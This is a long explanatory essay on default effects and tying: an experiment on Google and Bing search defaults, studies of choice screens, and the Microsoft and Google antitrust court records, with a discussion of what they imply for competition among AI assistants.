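In March and April 2024 the researchers recruited 2,354 desktop and laptop users through Prolific, an online survey panel, and had them install a browser extension that logged their searches. Everyone used either Google's Chrome, whose default search engine is Google, or Microsoft's Edge, whose default is Bing. To find out which engine each person's address bar used, the researchers asked them to search for "potato" and report which site it took them to. They dropped people who searched too little, gave inconsistent answers or removed the extension early. That left 1,461 people, 96% of whom mainly used Google.

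A small control group got instructions about bookmarks, and its search habits did not change. A second group of 149 Google users got something close to a choice screen. The researchers asked them which search engine they wanted as their default, showed them where the setting was and had them select their choice. Only 1.2% moved to Bing. If Google owed its position to the nuisance of changing a setting, many more people should have switched.

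The researchers offered most of the sample money to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose a default again without payment. Of those who had switched for $10, 33% kept Bing. The main difference between them and the 149 people above, who answered the same question, was that they had used Bing for two weeks. At the end of the two months, Bing still had 22% of searches among everyone offered money, including those who turned it down, compared with 2.5% in the group that chose without a trial.

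Google users had apparently underrated Bing. In an exit survey, 66% of those who chose to stay with Bing said it was better than they had expected, and 57% said they had got used to it. For half of the $10 group, the extension secretly reversed the order of Bing's results, putting the worst links first. These users rated the links only slightly below what they had expected of the real Bing, which shows how low their expectations had been. Yet the reversal cut Bing's eventual share by only 3.4 percentage points, a drop that could be chance, though the true drop could also be as large as 9 points.

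The last group got $10 to make Bing the default for only two days, and 81% accepted. After that, the researchers didn't remind them or ask them to choose again. Among those who switched, Bing still had 66% of searches after one week, 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months. The researchers asked those still using Bing why, and 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, while 38% said they preferred Bing.

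Bing ended with a larger share of searches among people who used it for two days and were not then asked to choose a search engine than among people who used it for two weeks and were asked. Among those who took the two-week offer and met its conditions, Bing had 35% of searches at the end, compared with 46% in the two-day group. The 11-point gap is a rough measure of how many people in the two-day group would have gone back to Google if asked. It is rough because the 46% comes from about 110 people, so the true figure could easily be nine points higher or lower.

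Bing's share also rose with the size of the payment. During the two weeks it was 31% among people offered $1, 64% among those offered $10 and 74% among those offered $25. Many Google users were therefore nearly indifferent between the two search engines, while about a quarter would not switch for $25.

### Cost, inattention and wrong beliefs

Allcott and colleagues built a model to separate three frictions that can keep someone on a default. Switching may take effort. The person may never think about it. Or they may think about it and stay because they wrongly believe the alternative is bad. In the model, the share of people who use the search engine that did *not* come with their browser is

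(1 − φ) · S(Δζ̃ − σ(1 − δ))

Here φ is the fraction of people who never pay attention, so only the remaining 1 − φ can switch. Δζ̃ is how much better or worse people believe the alternative to be. σ is the one-time cost of switching, and δ is how much people value the next fortnight relative to this one. Multiplying σ by 1 − δ spreads the cost over all the time they will spend with the new engine. S turns the result into a share of users, because tastes differ and some people will like the alternative even if most do not. Once people have tried the alternative, its true quality replaces what they believed.

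Each group in the experiment helps to measure switching costs, wrong beliefs or inattention. If switching costs were large, the people the researchers guided through the settings would have left Google more often than the control group did. The effect of wrong beliefs is the difference between the choices people made after a trial and the choices people made without one. Inattention explains why people in the two-day group took so long to switch back, and why many never did.

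The estimated switching cost is only 0.4 cents per two weeks, but 34% of users never reconsider their search engine. The others each have an 82% chance of doing so in any two-week period. The median Chrome user would need to be paid $3.20 to use Bing for two weeks, and $2.99 after having tried it. That 21-cent drop is enough to make many people switch because so many are close to indifferent.

Even if all Chrome users knew how good Bing was, the model implies that changing their default from Google to Bing would raise Bing's share from about 12% to about 46%. Among users who make a choice, 18% would pick Bing, but 34% of users never look at alternatives and keep the default. With Google as the default, Bing gets 18% of the remaining 66%, or about 12%. With Bing as the default, it gets the same 12% plus the 34% who never look.

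In Choi and Jeon's model of tying, users weigh their "psychological default bias" against the rival's better quality. About a third of the people in this experiment seem never to make that comparison. A platform owner can keep such people with a noticeably worse product, though presumably not with a useless one.

### What different policies would do

The researchers then adjusted their sample to match the real mix of Chrome and Edge users and used the model to simulate policies for the US desktop market. "Value to users" in the table is in dollars per person per year, compared with the present situation.

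| Policy | Bing's share | Value to users |
|---|---|---|
| Present situation | 11.1% | – |
| No frictions of any kind | 24.2% | +$5.92 |
| Choice screen on Chrome only | 12.4% | +$0.07 |
| Everyone chooses, on Chrome and Edge | 10.9% | +$5.47 |
| Bing as the default everywhere | 49.9% | −$72.93 |
| Bing as the default for two weeks, then a choice screen | 25.9% | +$0.06 |

If nobody faced any friction, Google would still have about three quarters of the search market, because most people prefer it, but Bing's share would more than double. A choice screen on Chrome would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share, because people would be choosing while they still had a wrong idea of Bing.

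Asking everyone to choose, including Edge users, would help Google slightly. Some people who use Bing because it came with Edge would prefer Google, and they outnumber the Chrome users who would switch from Google to Bing. They also account for nearly all of the $5.47 gain. The gain is about $42 a year for each Edge user and eight cents for each Chrome user.

Allcott and colleagues estimate that making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 percentage points to its market share and cost $73 per user per year. The loss falls on people who strongly prefer Google but never notice that they can switch back. It is a little hard to believe that someone who would refuse $25 to use Bing for two weeks would never notice this. They did test whether people pay attention when it is worth their while, but the data did not fit that explanation. It is more certain that users would lose than how much,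 because the amount depends on how the study treats the most devoted Google users. It caps any user's dislike of Bing at $25 per two weeks, and raising the cap to $50 increases the loss to about $110.

The policy with the best results starts people on Bing and asks them to choose a search engine after two weeks, when they have some experience with it. Google's share falls by 15 percentage points and users are no worse off. The researchers admit that this would be hard to carry out. A regulator also seems unlikely to move hundreds of millions of people to a product most of them like less, even for two weeks. None of the simulations accounts for Google's response, which would probably make the effects smaller.

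### What Google's data would be worth to Bing

A default might also reinforce itself if more users generate more data and that data improves the product. To test this, Allcott and colleagues used Bing's internal logs to find 43,991 search terms that Bing had no record of from the previous year. They followed each term for a year to see whether people became more likely to click the top result as Bing accumulated searches for it.

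Clicks also change for reasons unrelated to quality. People who search for a news event on its first day may want to read about it, while those who search later may only want to check a date. The researchers therefore counted only changes in clicks that came from Bing putting a different result at the top.

More data improved search results, but each additional search helped less. Going from one search for a term to 5,000 raised the chance that someone clicks the top result (the click-through rate) by 6.1 percentage points, or about half a point for every doubling. If Bing had all of Google's data, its overall click-through rate would rise from 23.5% to 24.8%. In the simulations, this left Google's market share unchanged to the first decimal place. People who never use Bing would not know that it had improved, and those who do use it did not respond much to better results.

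The researchers call this part of their work more speculative than the rest. They studied only new search terms and had to extrapolate to popular ones. They also measured only the value of queries and clicks, but a search engine gains from size in other ways. For example, indexing the web costs about the same for ten users as for a billion. Click records are also quite different from the conversations a developer might use to train an AI model, so the estimate provides little direct evidence about assistants.

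If this feedback is strong, it can make a tiny switching cost important. *The Competitive Effects of Search Engine Defaults* (Hovenkamp, 2024) models two search engines that improve as people use them. Before the two adjust their advertising, becoming the default raises an engine's share by σ / 2(t − η), where σ is the cost of switching, t is how strongly people's tastes differ, and η is how fast quality rises with the number of users. With σ at 0.1 and t at 1, the default adds 5 percentage points if use does not improve the product (η = 0) and 25 points if use improves it a great deal (η = 0.8). The Bing logs suggest that the true figure for search is towards the low end.

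### How far to trust the experiment

The participants were younger, better educated and more often white than American adults overall, and because they answer surveys for money, $10 may sway them more easily. They used their own computers, and defaults can be harder to change on computers managed by an employer. The experiment covered only desktops because parts of it would not work on a phone. Allcott and colleagues say switching costs could be higher on phones and in the search bars built into operating systems.

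Three of the five researchers used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing logs. A fourth, Matthew Gentzkow, has consulted for Google in litigation and belonged to a research network that Microsoft funded. In their summary for ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, they say Microsoft had no right to review the paper. They also filed their analysis plan before collecting data, which limits how much they could pick results afterwards. The findings don't suit either company particularly well, since most people prefer Google but its share is larger than it would be if people were better informed.

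An earlier experiment that used a different method supports the same conclusion. In *The Anticompetitive Stickiness of Default Applications*, Vásquez Duque had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, search for answers to trivia questions, with a bonus for correct answers. Half chose their search engine and half got one by default, according to his account on ProMarket. Letting workers choose made little difference to market shares, and mistaken beliefs about quality explained a good part of Google's lead.

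### Choice screens outside the laboratory

Regulatory interventions provide further, less controlled evidence. *Competition and Defaults in Online Search* (Decarolis, Li and Paternollo, 2025) compares Google's share of mobile search before and after interventions in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Russia and Turkey, using other countries as a control. Google's share fell by less than one percentage point in the European Economic Area and by more than ten points in both Russia and Turkey.

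The European remedy showed users a choice screen only while they were setting up a new Android phone, so most people never saw it, according to the 2023 working paper by the same researchers. In Russia, every Android user got a choice screen, with Google, Yandex and Mail.ru as the options. Turkey changed the contracts between Google and phone makers instead of showing users a choice screen, so manufacturers could negotiate a different default.

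Vásquez Duque objects to counting Russia and Turkey as evidence for choice screens. In *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)* (2025), he points out that Russia also ended Google's exclusive agreements and let phone makers preinstall rivals, and that Yandex may have benefited from being the national champion. In Turkey, the change came largely from Huawei, a popular brand there, making Yandex its default. If he is right, moving the default had a much larger effect than asking people to choose, as in the American experiment. But the change also required a rival that people already knew and that was willing to invest in the market.

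Decarolis and colleagues think Europe could have done better with its choice screen. In the working paper, they estimated that Google would have lost about 3 percentage points of market share if every Android phone had shown the screen, and about the same if the strongest local rival had always appeared on it. Either change would have been an improvement, but a small one given Google's share of well over 90%.

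Since March 2024 the EU's Digital Markets Act has required choice screens on Android and Apple devices. Vásquez Duque used page-view data from StatCounter, a web analytics service, to compare EU countries with other rich countries through early 2025. He found that the Act reduced Google's share of search by 0.56 percentage points and Chrome's share of browsing by 1.8 points. He also estimated that Microsoft's 2010 browser choice screen in Europe had an effect of about two points, and concluded that forced choice rarely leads more than 2% of people to switch.

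Akesson, Amlani and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage*, reach a much more favourable conclusion about the same law. They used weekly figures for Firefox in 27 EU countries and 43 others. They estimate that, from the fifteenth month after the rule took effect, daily use of Firefox in the EU was 113% higher on Apple devices and 12% higher on Android than it would otherwise have been. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the researchers.

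The two studies are largely compatible. Firefox averaged about 870,000 daily users on Apple devices across the EU from 2022 to 2025, so its user base can double with little effect on the market. Vásquez Duque found that neither Firefox nor Opera gained as much as half a percentage point. Doubling still matters a great deal to Mozilla, and might determine whether a small browser's developer can pay its engineers.

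Time also explains some of the difference. On Apple devices the effect was about 12% in the first month and kept growing, while on Android it began at zero. A study that stops after a year misses some of that growth, particularly on Android, where people see the screen only when they get a new phone or reset an old one, except on Google's Pixel phones. Akesson and colleagues made a rough estimate of the effect on Android users who saw the screen. About 36% of Europeans in one survey planned to buy a phone within a year, and dividing the 12% increase on Android by 36% gives 33%. If none of the Samsung phones, about half of the Android phones in use, showed the screen, the effect would be 68%.

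Apple showed its choice screen to existing users when they opened Safari. At first they could tap "Not Now", but a later version made them scroll through the whole list and choose, and it put the chosen browser in Safari's place at the bottom of the home screen. On most Android phones, Chrome stayed at the bottom of the home screen whatever the user picked. The researchers cannot say which of these differences mattered most because they occurred together.

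Companies that compete with Google say that such details matter a lot. DuckDuckGo, a privacy-focused search engine, told the UK regulator that about 40% more people picked it on a newer version of the Android screen than on the old one, in countries where it is about as well known as in Britain. For *Can browser choice screens be effective* (2023), Mozilla had people set up a simulated phone or computer and found that the order of the options and when people were asked changed their choices. Vásquez Duque replies that people in a paid study take an interest in a choice screen that they lack when they just want to use their new phone. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* reports that Europeans have picked Firefox more than six million times through the new screens and that people who arrive this way are five times as likely to stay. But people who pick Firefox from a list of twelve browsers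 were probably keener on it to begin with.

### From search engines to AI assistants

None of these studies tested an AI assistant. Bhargava, Kramer and Wipusinawan (2025) expect preset defaults to spread to chatbots next, and the choice-screen rule in the Digital Markets Act covers virtual assistants as well as browsers and search engines. But drawing conclusions about Gemini or Copilot from the search experiments requires inference, and some of the results apply to assistants much better than others.

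The finding about experience probably carries over to AI assistants. As with search engines, people cannot judge an assistant from its description, and they may underestimate one they have never used. But many people have already tried an assistant that did not come with their phone. Most ChatGPT users sought it out, and someone who has asked it to rewrite a letter has a fair idea of what it can do.

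This matters because Google users underrated Bing, but Bing users knew quite well what Google was like. When Bing users were asked to choose, Google got 18% of their searches. When they were first paid to use Google for two weeks and then chose freely, it got 16%, no more than without the trial. Among assistants, the best-known one is not the one that a phone's power button opens. An Android owner with Gemini, or an office worker with Copilot, therefore resembles an Edge user with Bing more than a Chrome user with Google.

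In the model, Google's share among Edge users would rise from 22% to 34% if everyone made an informed choice, so about one Edge user in nine stays with Bing only because of the default. That helps Microsoft but has hardly shut Google out. But the estimate comes from only 65 Bing users, and it leaves out people who disliked what came with Windows and installed Chrome. On that evidence, a platform's default would take some users from ChatGPT without doing it great harm.

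The prospects are worse for a developer that few people have tried. Its position is closer to that of Bing among Chrome users, who did not choose Bing when asked because they thought it was much worse than it is. A choice screen would help such a developer little, and the default would keep people from finding out that they had underestimated its product. Knowledge of assistants also goes out of date, so someone who gave up on an assistant in 2024 would have a poor idea of the same product in late 2026. The model does not account for this because it assumes that quality stays the same and that people learn all they need to know in a fortnight.

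Defaults may be more powerful for assistants than other results from search suggest. Switching costs were close to zero in search because a search engine holds little that its users would miss, whereas an assistant may have a long memory of its user. Phones add further obstacles. In the American experiment, Bing worked as well as Google in the address bar, and users could put it there with a few clicks. If a phone maker reserves system functions for its own assistant, people who choose that assistant are neither inattentive nor misinformed, and redesigning the choice screen will not change their minds until rivals have the same access.

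Defaults also matter less for assistants than for search, because people can more easily use several assistants for different jobs. The researchers paid people to make at least 90% of their searches on Bing, but the participants hardly used a second engine in ordinary life either. An address bar has only one default, and few people go out of their way to search elsewhere. People who use the default assistant for quick requests may not use it for harder ones, which are worth more to a developer that relies on subscriptions.

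An experiment on phones would settle some of this. *Competition by Design* (Kandula, Cohney and Mayer, 2026) describes a search experiment with fifteen conditions, including an iPhone ballot with Google in last place, another without Google, and a shortcut that automatically sets DuckDuckGo as the default. The researchers were still collecting data when they wrote the paper. The same approach might work for assistants, if phone makers let users reassign the button that opens them.

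Until someone does that, the two-day group is the closest comparison to Google's replacement of its old Assistant with Gemini on people's phones. In both cases a new product took a familiar place and nobody later asked users to choose, though the people in the experiment had agreed to the change and got $10. About half of those who stayed with Bing had come to prefer it, and the rest had not got round to leaving. Rising use of Gemini could come from either kind of user.

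## The court record on Microsoft's browser and media player

Experiments on defaults last weeks or months, and the companies in them do not fight back. In the 1990s, by contrast, Microsoft spent years using Windows to promote its web browser, Internet Explorer, against the more popular Netscape Navigator. The US Department of Justice and a group of states sued in May 1998. Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson tried the case without a jury, with many of Microsoft's internal emails in evidence. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Findings of Fact* (1999) gives his account of what happened.

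### Why Microsoft feared a browser

At the time, Windows ran on at least 95% of PCs with Intel-compatible processors. Jackson attributed this largely to a chicken-and-egg problem he called the applications barrier to entry. People want an operating system that runs many programs, and software companies write first for the system most people use. Windows had more than 70,000 programs. IBM spent tens of millions of dollars courting developers for OS/2 Warp, its own system, which reached about 2,500 programs and 10% of the market before IBM gave up in 1996. Apple's Mac had 12,000 programs, but most Windows users did not see it as a real alternative.

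A program written for one operating system will not run on another until someone adapts it, because it relies on the first system's built-in functions, such as drawing a box on the screen. Developers reach those functions through application programming interfaces, or APIs. Navigator had a few APIs of its own and ran on more than fifteen operating systems, so a program that used only Navigator's functions would run on all of them. If developers wrote enough such programs, people could choose an operating system on price and quality, and Windows would lose its protection from rivals. Navigator also threatened Windows more than OS/2 did, because people could use it without giving up Windows.

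Navigator and Java, a set of programming tools from Sun Microsystems that came with it, were still some way from threatening Windows. Together they had fewer than 1,000 APIs, while Windows 98 had nearly 10,000. But Bill Gates, who ran Microsoft, had warned his executives in May 1995 that Netscape wanted to "commoditize the underlying operating system." In Carlton and Waldman's model, this fear is what motivates a company to tie its products.

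### What Microsoft did about it

In June 1995 Microsoft executives offered Netscape a "special relationship." Netscape could have the browser business on other systems and get early technical help if it did not compete with the internet functions Microsoft was building into Windows 95. Netscape declined. It then waited until late October for an interface it needed to finish its Windows 95 browser, and so missed most of the holiday season.

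Microsoft also improved its own browser, Internet Explorer. The team working on it grew from five or six people in early 1995 to more than a thousand by 1999, and Microsoft spent over $100 million a year on development. It gave the browser away, while Netscape was charging for licenses. Microsoft's executives doubted that a good free browser would be enough, because millions of people already liked Navigator. They therefore concentrated on new PCs and the software supplied by internet providers, where most people got their browsers. Downloading a browser over a 1990s telephone line was slow and put off beginners. Netscape could mail out CDs, but people used fewer than 2% of such disks as intended.

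Microsoft's Windows licenses barred PC makers from removing the Internet Explorer icon, changing what a new computer showed when it first started, or rearranging the desktop. PC makers could still add Navigator, but many left it out because a second browser meant more testing and more calls from confused beginners to help lines that the PC makers paid for. They could not refuse the license terms because they depended on Windows. IBM calculated in 1995 that its PC business would lose 70% to 90% of its sales volume without Windows 95.

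Microsoft made Internet Explorer harder to remove. In the first release of Windows 95, it was a separate program that was easy to uninstall. From August 1996, Microsoft put browsing code into files that Windows needed for other purposes, so that deleting those files would cripple the computer. A few months later James Allchin, a senior executive, argued for going further. He wrote that if the two browsers were equally good, Netscape would win with its 80% share, because "once people are used to a product it is hard to change them." Windows 98 came with no way to uninstall Internet Explorer, and it opened Internet Explorer for certain tasks even if the user had picked another default. PC makers wanted Windows 98 for its support of new hardware, but Microsoft delayed it so that the next version of the browser could ship inside it. Edward Felten, a computer scientist who testified for the government,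 wrote a program that removed web browsing from Windows 98 and made Windows run slightly faster.

Microsoft made exclusive deals with fourteen of the fifteen largest internet providers in North America. AOL, the most important, got a place in a folder on the Windows desktop, although it competed with Microsoft's own online service. In return, AOL agreed not to promote any other browser and to supply other browsers to at most 15% of its subscribers, only if they asked. Other providers typically agreed to keep Navigator below 25% of the software they shipped.

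Microsoft used Office as leverage over Apple. About 90% of Mac users who had an office suite used Microsoft's, and in 1997 many people doubted that Apple would survive. Microsoft threatened to cancel the nearly finished Mac version of Office. In August 1997 Apple agreed to make Internet Explorer the default browser on the Mac and to keep other browsers' icons off the desktop, and Microsoft agreed to keep updating Office for at least five years. When an Apple commitment came up the following year, one Microsoft manager wrote that "we can use Office as a club."

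### How the shares moved

Jackson drew on Microsoft's internal estimates and on figures from AdKnowledge, an advertising company that counted which browsers loaded the ads it served.

| Date | Navigator | Internet Explorer | Source of the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | above 80% | about 5% | Microsoft |
| January 1997 | 77% | 20% | AdKnowledge |
| November 1997 | 55% | 36% | Microsoft |
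| August 1998 | 48% | 49% | AdKnowledge |
| January 2001 | below 40% | above 60% | Jackson's forecast |

The sources measure slightly different things, but they agree on the direction of the change and roughly on its size. If anything, AdKnowledge undercounted Internet Explorer, because it missed some page views by AOL subscribers. Microsoft's economist, Richard Schmalensee, presented a survey in which Navigator held steady at 55% or 56% for most of 1997 while Internet Explorer took users from smaller browsers. Jackson gave the survey no weight because many respondents had misunderstood the questions and Microsoft's own planners had put Navigator above 80% in August 1996.

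By one estimate, Navigator's American user base grew from 15 million in 1996 to 33 million in December 1998. Microsoft gained share mostly by winning new users. In the second half of 1997, 57% of new browser users chose or received Internet Explorer, and 39% Navigator. So many people were going online for the first time that this changed the market quickly. Netscape agreed to sell itself to AOL in November 1998, less than four years after it released Navigator.

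It is harder to tell how much of this came from bundling. Jackson accepted that the shift would probably not have happened if Internet Explorer had stayed as poor as it was in 1995. He found that by late 1996 the average user could not see much difference between the two browsers. But Internet Explorer's gains sped up after version 3.0, which came close to Navigator's quality, and months before version 4.0, the first to win many head-to-head reviews. He concluded that better quality could not explain the rise, and Microsoft's own research supported this conclusion. An internal presentation from February 1998 described the two as "parity products" that gave customers no strong reason to switch.

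Parity could still have been enough to win many newcomers if one product was free and already on the computer. Jackson thought that shipping the browser with Windows at no extra charge probably helped but would not have been decisive, and that Microsoft might have done it even without a monopoly to protect. PC makers could still have met the demand for Navigator, which stayed higher than the demand for Internet Explorer well into 1998, and including a browser in Windows had no effect on what internet providers handed out. In his view, Microsoft overtook Netscape within three years because it added restrictions and exclusive deals to the bundle. No one can observe what would have happened if Microsoft had only bundled the browser. The American record is therefore good evidence about the whole campaign but much weaker evidence about bundling alone.

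### What the appeals court decided

Jackson ruled that Microsoft had broken the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, in three ways, and in June 2000 he ordered the company to split in two. A year later, seven judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit reviewed his ruling in *United States of America v. Microsoft Corporation* (2001).

The appeals court upheld the central finding, that Microsoft had illegally maintained its Windows monopoly, but not every part of it. For each practice, the government had to show harm to competition. If Microsoft then offered a justification, the government had to rebut it or show that the harm outweighed the benefit.

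| What Microsoft did | Appeals court's ruling |
|---|---|
| Stopped PC makers from removing icons, changing the first start-up or altering the desktop | Illegal |
| Stopped PC makers from automatically replacing the Windows desktop with another interface | Lawful |
| Took Internet Explorer off the list of removable programs and mixed its code with Windows code | Illegal |
| Overrode the user's choice of default browser for some tasks | No liability, because the government did not answer Microsoft's technical reasons |
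| Gave the browser away and paid internet providers for each customer they signed up on it | Lawful |
| Made exclusive deals with internet providers, software companies and Apple | Illegal |
| Made promotional deals with website publishers | No liability, because the government did not show a substantial effect |
| Built a faster version of Java that was incompatible with Sun's | Lawful |
| Misled Java developers and threatened Intel over its support for Java | Illegal |

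Microsoft argued that its copyright in Windows entitled it to license the program as it liked. The judges rejected this, comparing it to a claim that people can't be liable for what they do with a baseball bat they own. They also held that Microsoft was not excused by the fact that anyone could still download Navigator, because it had closed off Netscape's cheaper ways to reach users.

Microsoft had a better argument about causation. Jackson had found too little evidence that, without Microsoft's conduct, Navigator and Java would already have brought real competition to operating systems. The appeals court did not require such evidence and asked only whether shutting out young rivals is the kind of conduct that could reasonably help a monopoly last, and whether Navigator and Java were plausible threats at the time. The judges called this test "rather edentulous," meaning toothless, but feared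 that a stricter one would encourage monopolists to crush rivals early, before anyone could prove what they might have become. The rule is sensible for a court, but it means that Microsoft's defeat does not establish that Netscape would ever have weakened the Windows monopoly.

The judges reversed Jackson's finding that Microsoft had tried to monopolize browsers. The government had to define a browser market and show that something would keep new browsers out of it, and it did neither properly. Jackson had noted that people were reluctant to change browsers, but the judges saw no evidence that they were more reluctant to do this than to change brands of cereal. They did not send the question back to the trial court. The case established that Microsoft had protected its position in operating systems, but left open whether it could have gained a lasting browser monopoly.

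Jackson had judged the tie under a rule that makes tying automatically illegal when a seller has market power in one product, makes customers take a separate second product with it, and so affects a substantial amount of trade. The appeals court refused to apply the rule to software that other programs run on. The test for whether two products are separate depends on how people bought them in the past, so the first carmaker to build in a starter motor could have been found liable. Nearly all the other makers of operating systems, including those without any market power, also bundled a browser, which suggested that customers liked the combination. Software developers also gained if they could count on every computer having the browser's functions.

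The judges sent the tying claim back for a trial under the "rule of reason," which weighs a tie's harms against its benefits. The government would have had to prove that the tie harmed competition among browsers, without relying on barriers to entry it had failed to establish at the first trial. It dropped the claim in September 2001 instead, so no US court weighed the harms and benefits of putting Internet Explorer into Windows.

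The appeals court also threw out the order to break up Microsoft. Judge Jackson had refused to hear evidence on disputed facts about the break-up and had barely explained how it would restore competition. He had also given secret interviews to reporters while the case was under way, so the court sent the case to a different judge.

### The settlement

The Justice Department announced in September 2001 that it would no longer seek a break-up. The department and nine of the states settled with Microsoft that November, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly approved most of the terms a year later. The settlement let PC makers hide Internet Explorer's icons, install rival browsers and make one of them the default, and it barred Microsoft from punishing them for doing so. It also required Microsoft to offer the largest PC makers uniform license terms and to publish the Windows interfaces that its own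 browser and similar programs used. A small committee of technical experts checked that Microsoft complied.

The settlement did not require Microsoft to remove the browser's code from Windows. Massachusetts objected to this, among other things, and lost on appeal in 2004. Most of the terms were due to last five years, but the court extended parts of them until May 2011. They came too late to help Netscape, as Internet Explorer already had well over 90% of browser use when Kollar-Kotelly approved the settlement in 2002. In 2003 Microsoft paid AOL, which by then owned Netscape, $750 million to settle AOL's lawsuit.

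### Europe's cases on the media player and the browser

The European Commission's first case is a cleaner test of bundling. In March 2004 the Commission fined Microsoft €497 million, partly for withholding information that rival makers of server software needed and partly for tying Windows Media Player to Windows. PC makers were free to install a competing player such as RealPlayer alongside Microsoft's, and many did. The Commission objected that Microsoft's player was still on practically every new PC. It argued that music and video publishers would therefore prefer Microsoft's file formats, which would draw more people to the player, in a feedback loop much like the one that protected Windows. Microsoft answered that people commonly used more than one player and publishers commonly offered more than one format.

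The Commission ordered Microsoft to sell a version of Windows without the player, but let it keep selling the full version. Microsoft charged the same price for both. In roughly the first nine months, PC makers and shops bought fewer than 2,000 copies of the reduced version and more than 35 million of the ordinary one. Those sales are weak evidence of how much people valued Microsoft's player, since few customers would choose a version with less in it at the same price. The order also could not have weakened the loop unless large numbers of PCs had shipped without the player.

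In September 2007 the EU's Court of First Instance upheld the tying decision and the fine. Unlike the American judges, it accepted a case based largely on predicted harm. The Commission had to show only that the player's presence everywhere was likely to weaken competition, not that Microsoft had already driven out its rivals.

Microsoft's player never became the gateway that the Commission feared. Many people moved their music to Apple's iTunes, and online video mostly used Adobe's Flash, as YouTube did from its start in 2005. RealPlayer, the early leader, faded anyway, and its maker, RealNetworks, settled with Microsoft in 2005 for $761 million. Having a player on nearly every PC was therefore not enough for Microsoft to control the market for long, even though hardly anyone used the remedy, but it may have contributed to RealPlayer's decline.

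The Commission turned to the browser after Opera, a Norwegian browser company, complained in 2007. Microsoft proposed to sell Windows 7 in Europe with no browser at all, then agreed in December 2009 to show a choice screen for five years. The screen offered up to twelve browsers, with the five most popular listed first in random order. It appeared from March 2010, and by November people had downloaded 84 million browsers through it. Many of them would have found Firefox or Chrome without the screen, which is why Vásquez Duque estimates that it changed market shares by only about two percentage points.

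A Windows 7 update then left out the browser choice screen. About 15 million Europeans who should have seen it between May 2011 and July 2012 did not. Microsoft blamed a technical error. The Commission had relied on Microsoft's own reports that it was complying, and opened an investigation only after the screen had been missing for more than a year. In March 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million, its first fine on a company for breaking a commitment of this kind.

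### Two readings of Internet Explorer's decline

Internet Explorer peaked at around 95% of browser use in the early 2000s. Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 and no major new version until October 2006. A nonprofit released Firefox in November 2004, having built it from code that Netscape made public in 1998. Google released Chrome in September 2008, and it overtook Internet Explorer worldwide in May 2012, according to StatCounter. Microsoft's later browser, Edge, also comes with Windows but has never come close to Chrome's share of use.

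One explanation for Google's rise is that the court case restrained Microsoft. Google grew while most people reached its search engine through Internet Explorer. Microsoft could have steered them elsewhere or pressed PC makers to leave out Google's software, as it had with Netscape's, but it was now under a court order and government lawyers were watching. When Google complained in 2007 that Windows Vista put its desktop search program at a disadvantage, Microsoft agreed to change Vista. Gates said in 2019 that the case had distracted the company and that without it people would be using Microsoft's phone software instead of Android. He has an obvious reason to prefer this explanation to one that blames Microsoft's products. Still, a company that has just escaped a break-up probably behaves more carefully, though nobody can measure what it would otherwise have done.

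On the other reading, the market corrected itself. Internet Explorer stagnated, became notorious for security holes, and lost to better products. Faster connections removed the obstacle Jackson had described, because downloading a browser no longer took much time or skill. Internet Explorer also lost share in countries that never had a choice screen, and in Europe before the screen appeared. Most early Firefox users downloaded it themselves, so the freedom the settlement gave PC makers can explain little of its growth.

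The timing supports the second account for browsers, while the first is more convincing for search. But the correction depended on money and distribution from outside the browser business. The nonprofit behind Firefox got most of its income from Google, which paid to be the browser's default search engine. Google advertised Chrome on its own home page, one of the most visited pages in the world. By then no independent company was challenging Microsoft with a browser it sold for money, as Netscape had in 1995.

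### What carries over to AI assistants

The American case centered on the threat that Netscape's Navigator browser posed to Windows. Navigator could spread alongside Windows, developers could build on it, and it worked the same way on many systems. An independent assistant such as ChatGPT is fairly similar. People can use it on whatever phone they have, outside companies can connect their services to it, and users can keep using it when they switch from an iPhone to an Android phone or a laptop. If it made people care less about which phone they owned, Apple and Google would have a reason to hold it back even if their own assistants made no money. Its developer also depends on the platform owner for access to system functions, as Netscape did in 1995.

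The resemblance is weaker for WhatsApp, because a rival chatbot inside the app does not give people another way to message their friends. If Meta favors its own assistant, the likelier motive is to win users for that assistant. That motive is closer to the browser monopolization claim, which the US government lost, than to the claim it won. An American plaintiff would therefore find it easier to argue that a company had held back a rival assistant to protect its phone operating system, because the appeals court's lenient test of causation would apply.

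The browser history also gives a rough idea of how long a bundled product can stay ahead. Internet Explorer caught up with Navigator in the late summer of 1998 and led every rival until 2012. Its first serious challenger, Firefox, took six years to appear. The lead did end, but a company that has to raise money every year or two cannot wait fourteen years for the leader to falter. Microsoft also made a serious mistake by going five years without a major new version. Platform owners that keep improving their assistants might stay ahead for longer, although AI models now go out of date much faster than browsers did.

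ChatGPT's early lead might not protect it. Netscape Navigator's share of browser use fell from more than 80% in January 1996 to about half by August 1998, before most eventual users had chosen a browser. But assistants already have more than a billion users, so a platform owner now has fewer new users to win than Microsoft had and must persuade more people to leave a product they know.

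## The court record on Google's contracts for Android and search

In 2005 Google was in a position similar to Netscape's, because most people reached its search engine through software that other companies controlled, chiefly Microsoft's Internet Explorer. That year Google bought the company developing Android and began paying Apple to make Google the only default search engine in the Safari browser. Both steps protected Google from platform owners who might favor their own search engines. Courts in Europe and the United States later ruled that Google's contracts with phone makers, and in the American case also with Apple, went further and kept competing search engines from reaching users.

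### Three kinds of Android contract

Google publishes Android's source code, and anyone can download and change it. Programmers call a modified version a fork. But the free code covers only the basics of the system, and phone makers need a license for Google's own apps, including the Play Store, where Android users get most of their other apps. By 2018 Android ran on about 80% of smart mobile devices, and a phone maker could hardly sell an Android phone in Europe without the Play Store.

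The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2026) describes how Google used that license. A phone maker that wanted the Play Store had to preinstall the Google Search app and, from August 2012, the Chrome browser. It paid no fee and could add a competing search app or browser, but it could not leave Google's out.

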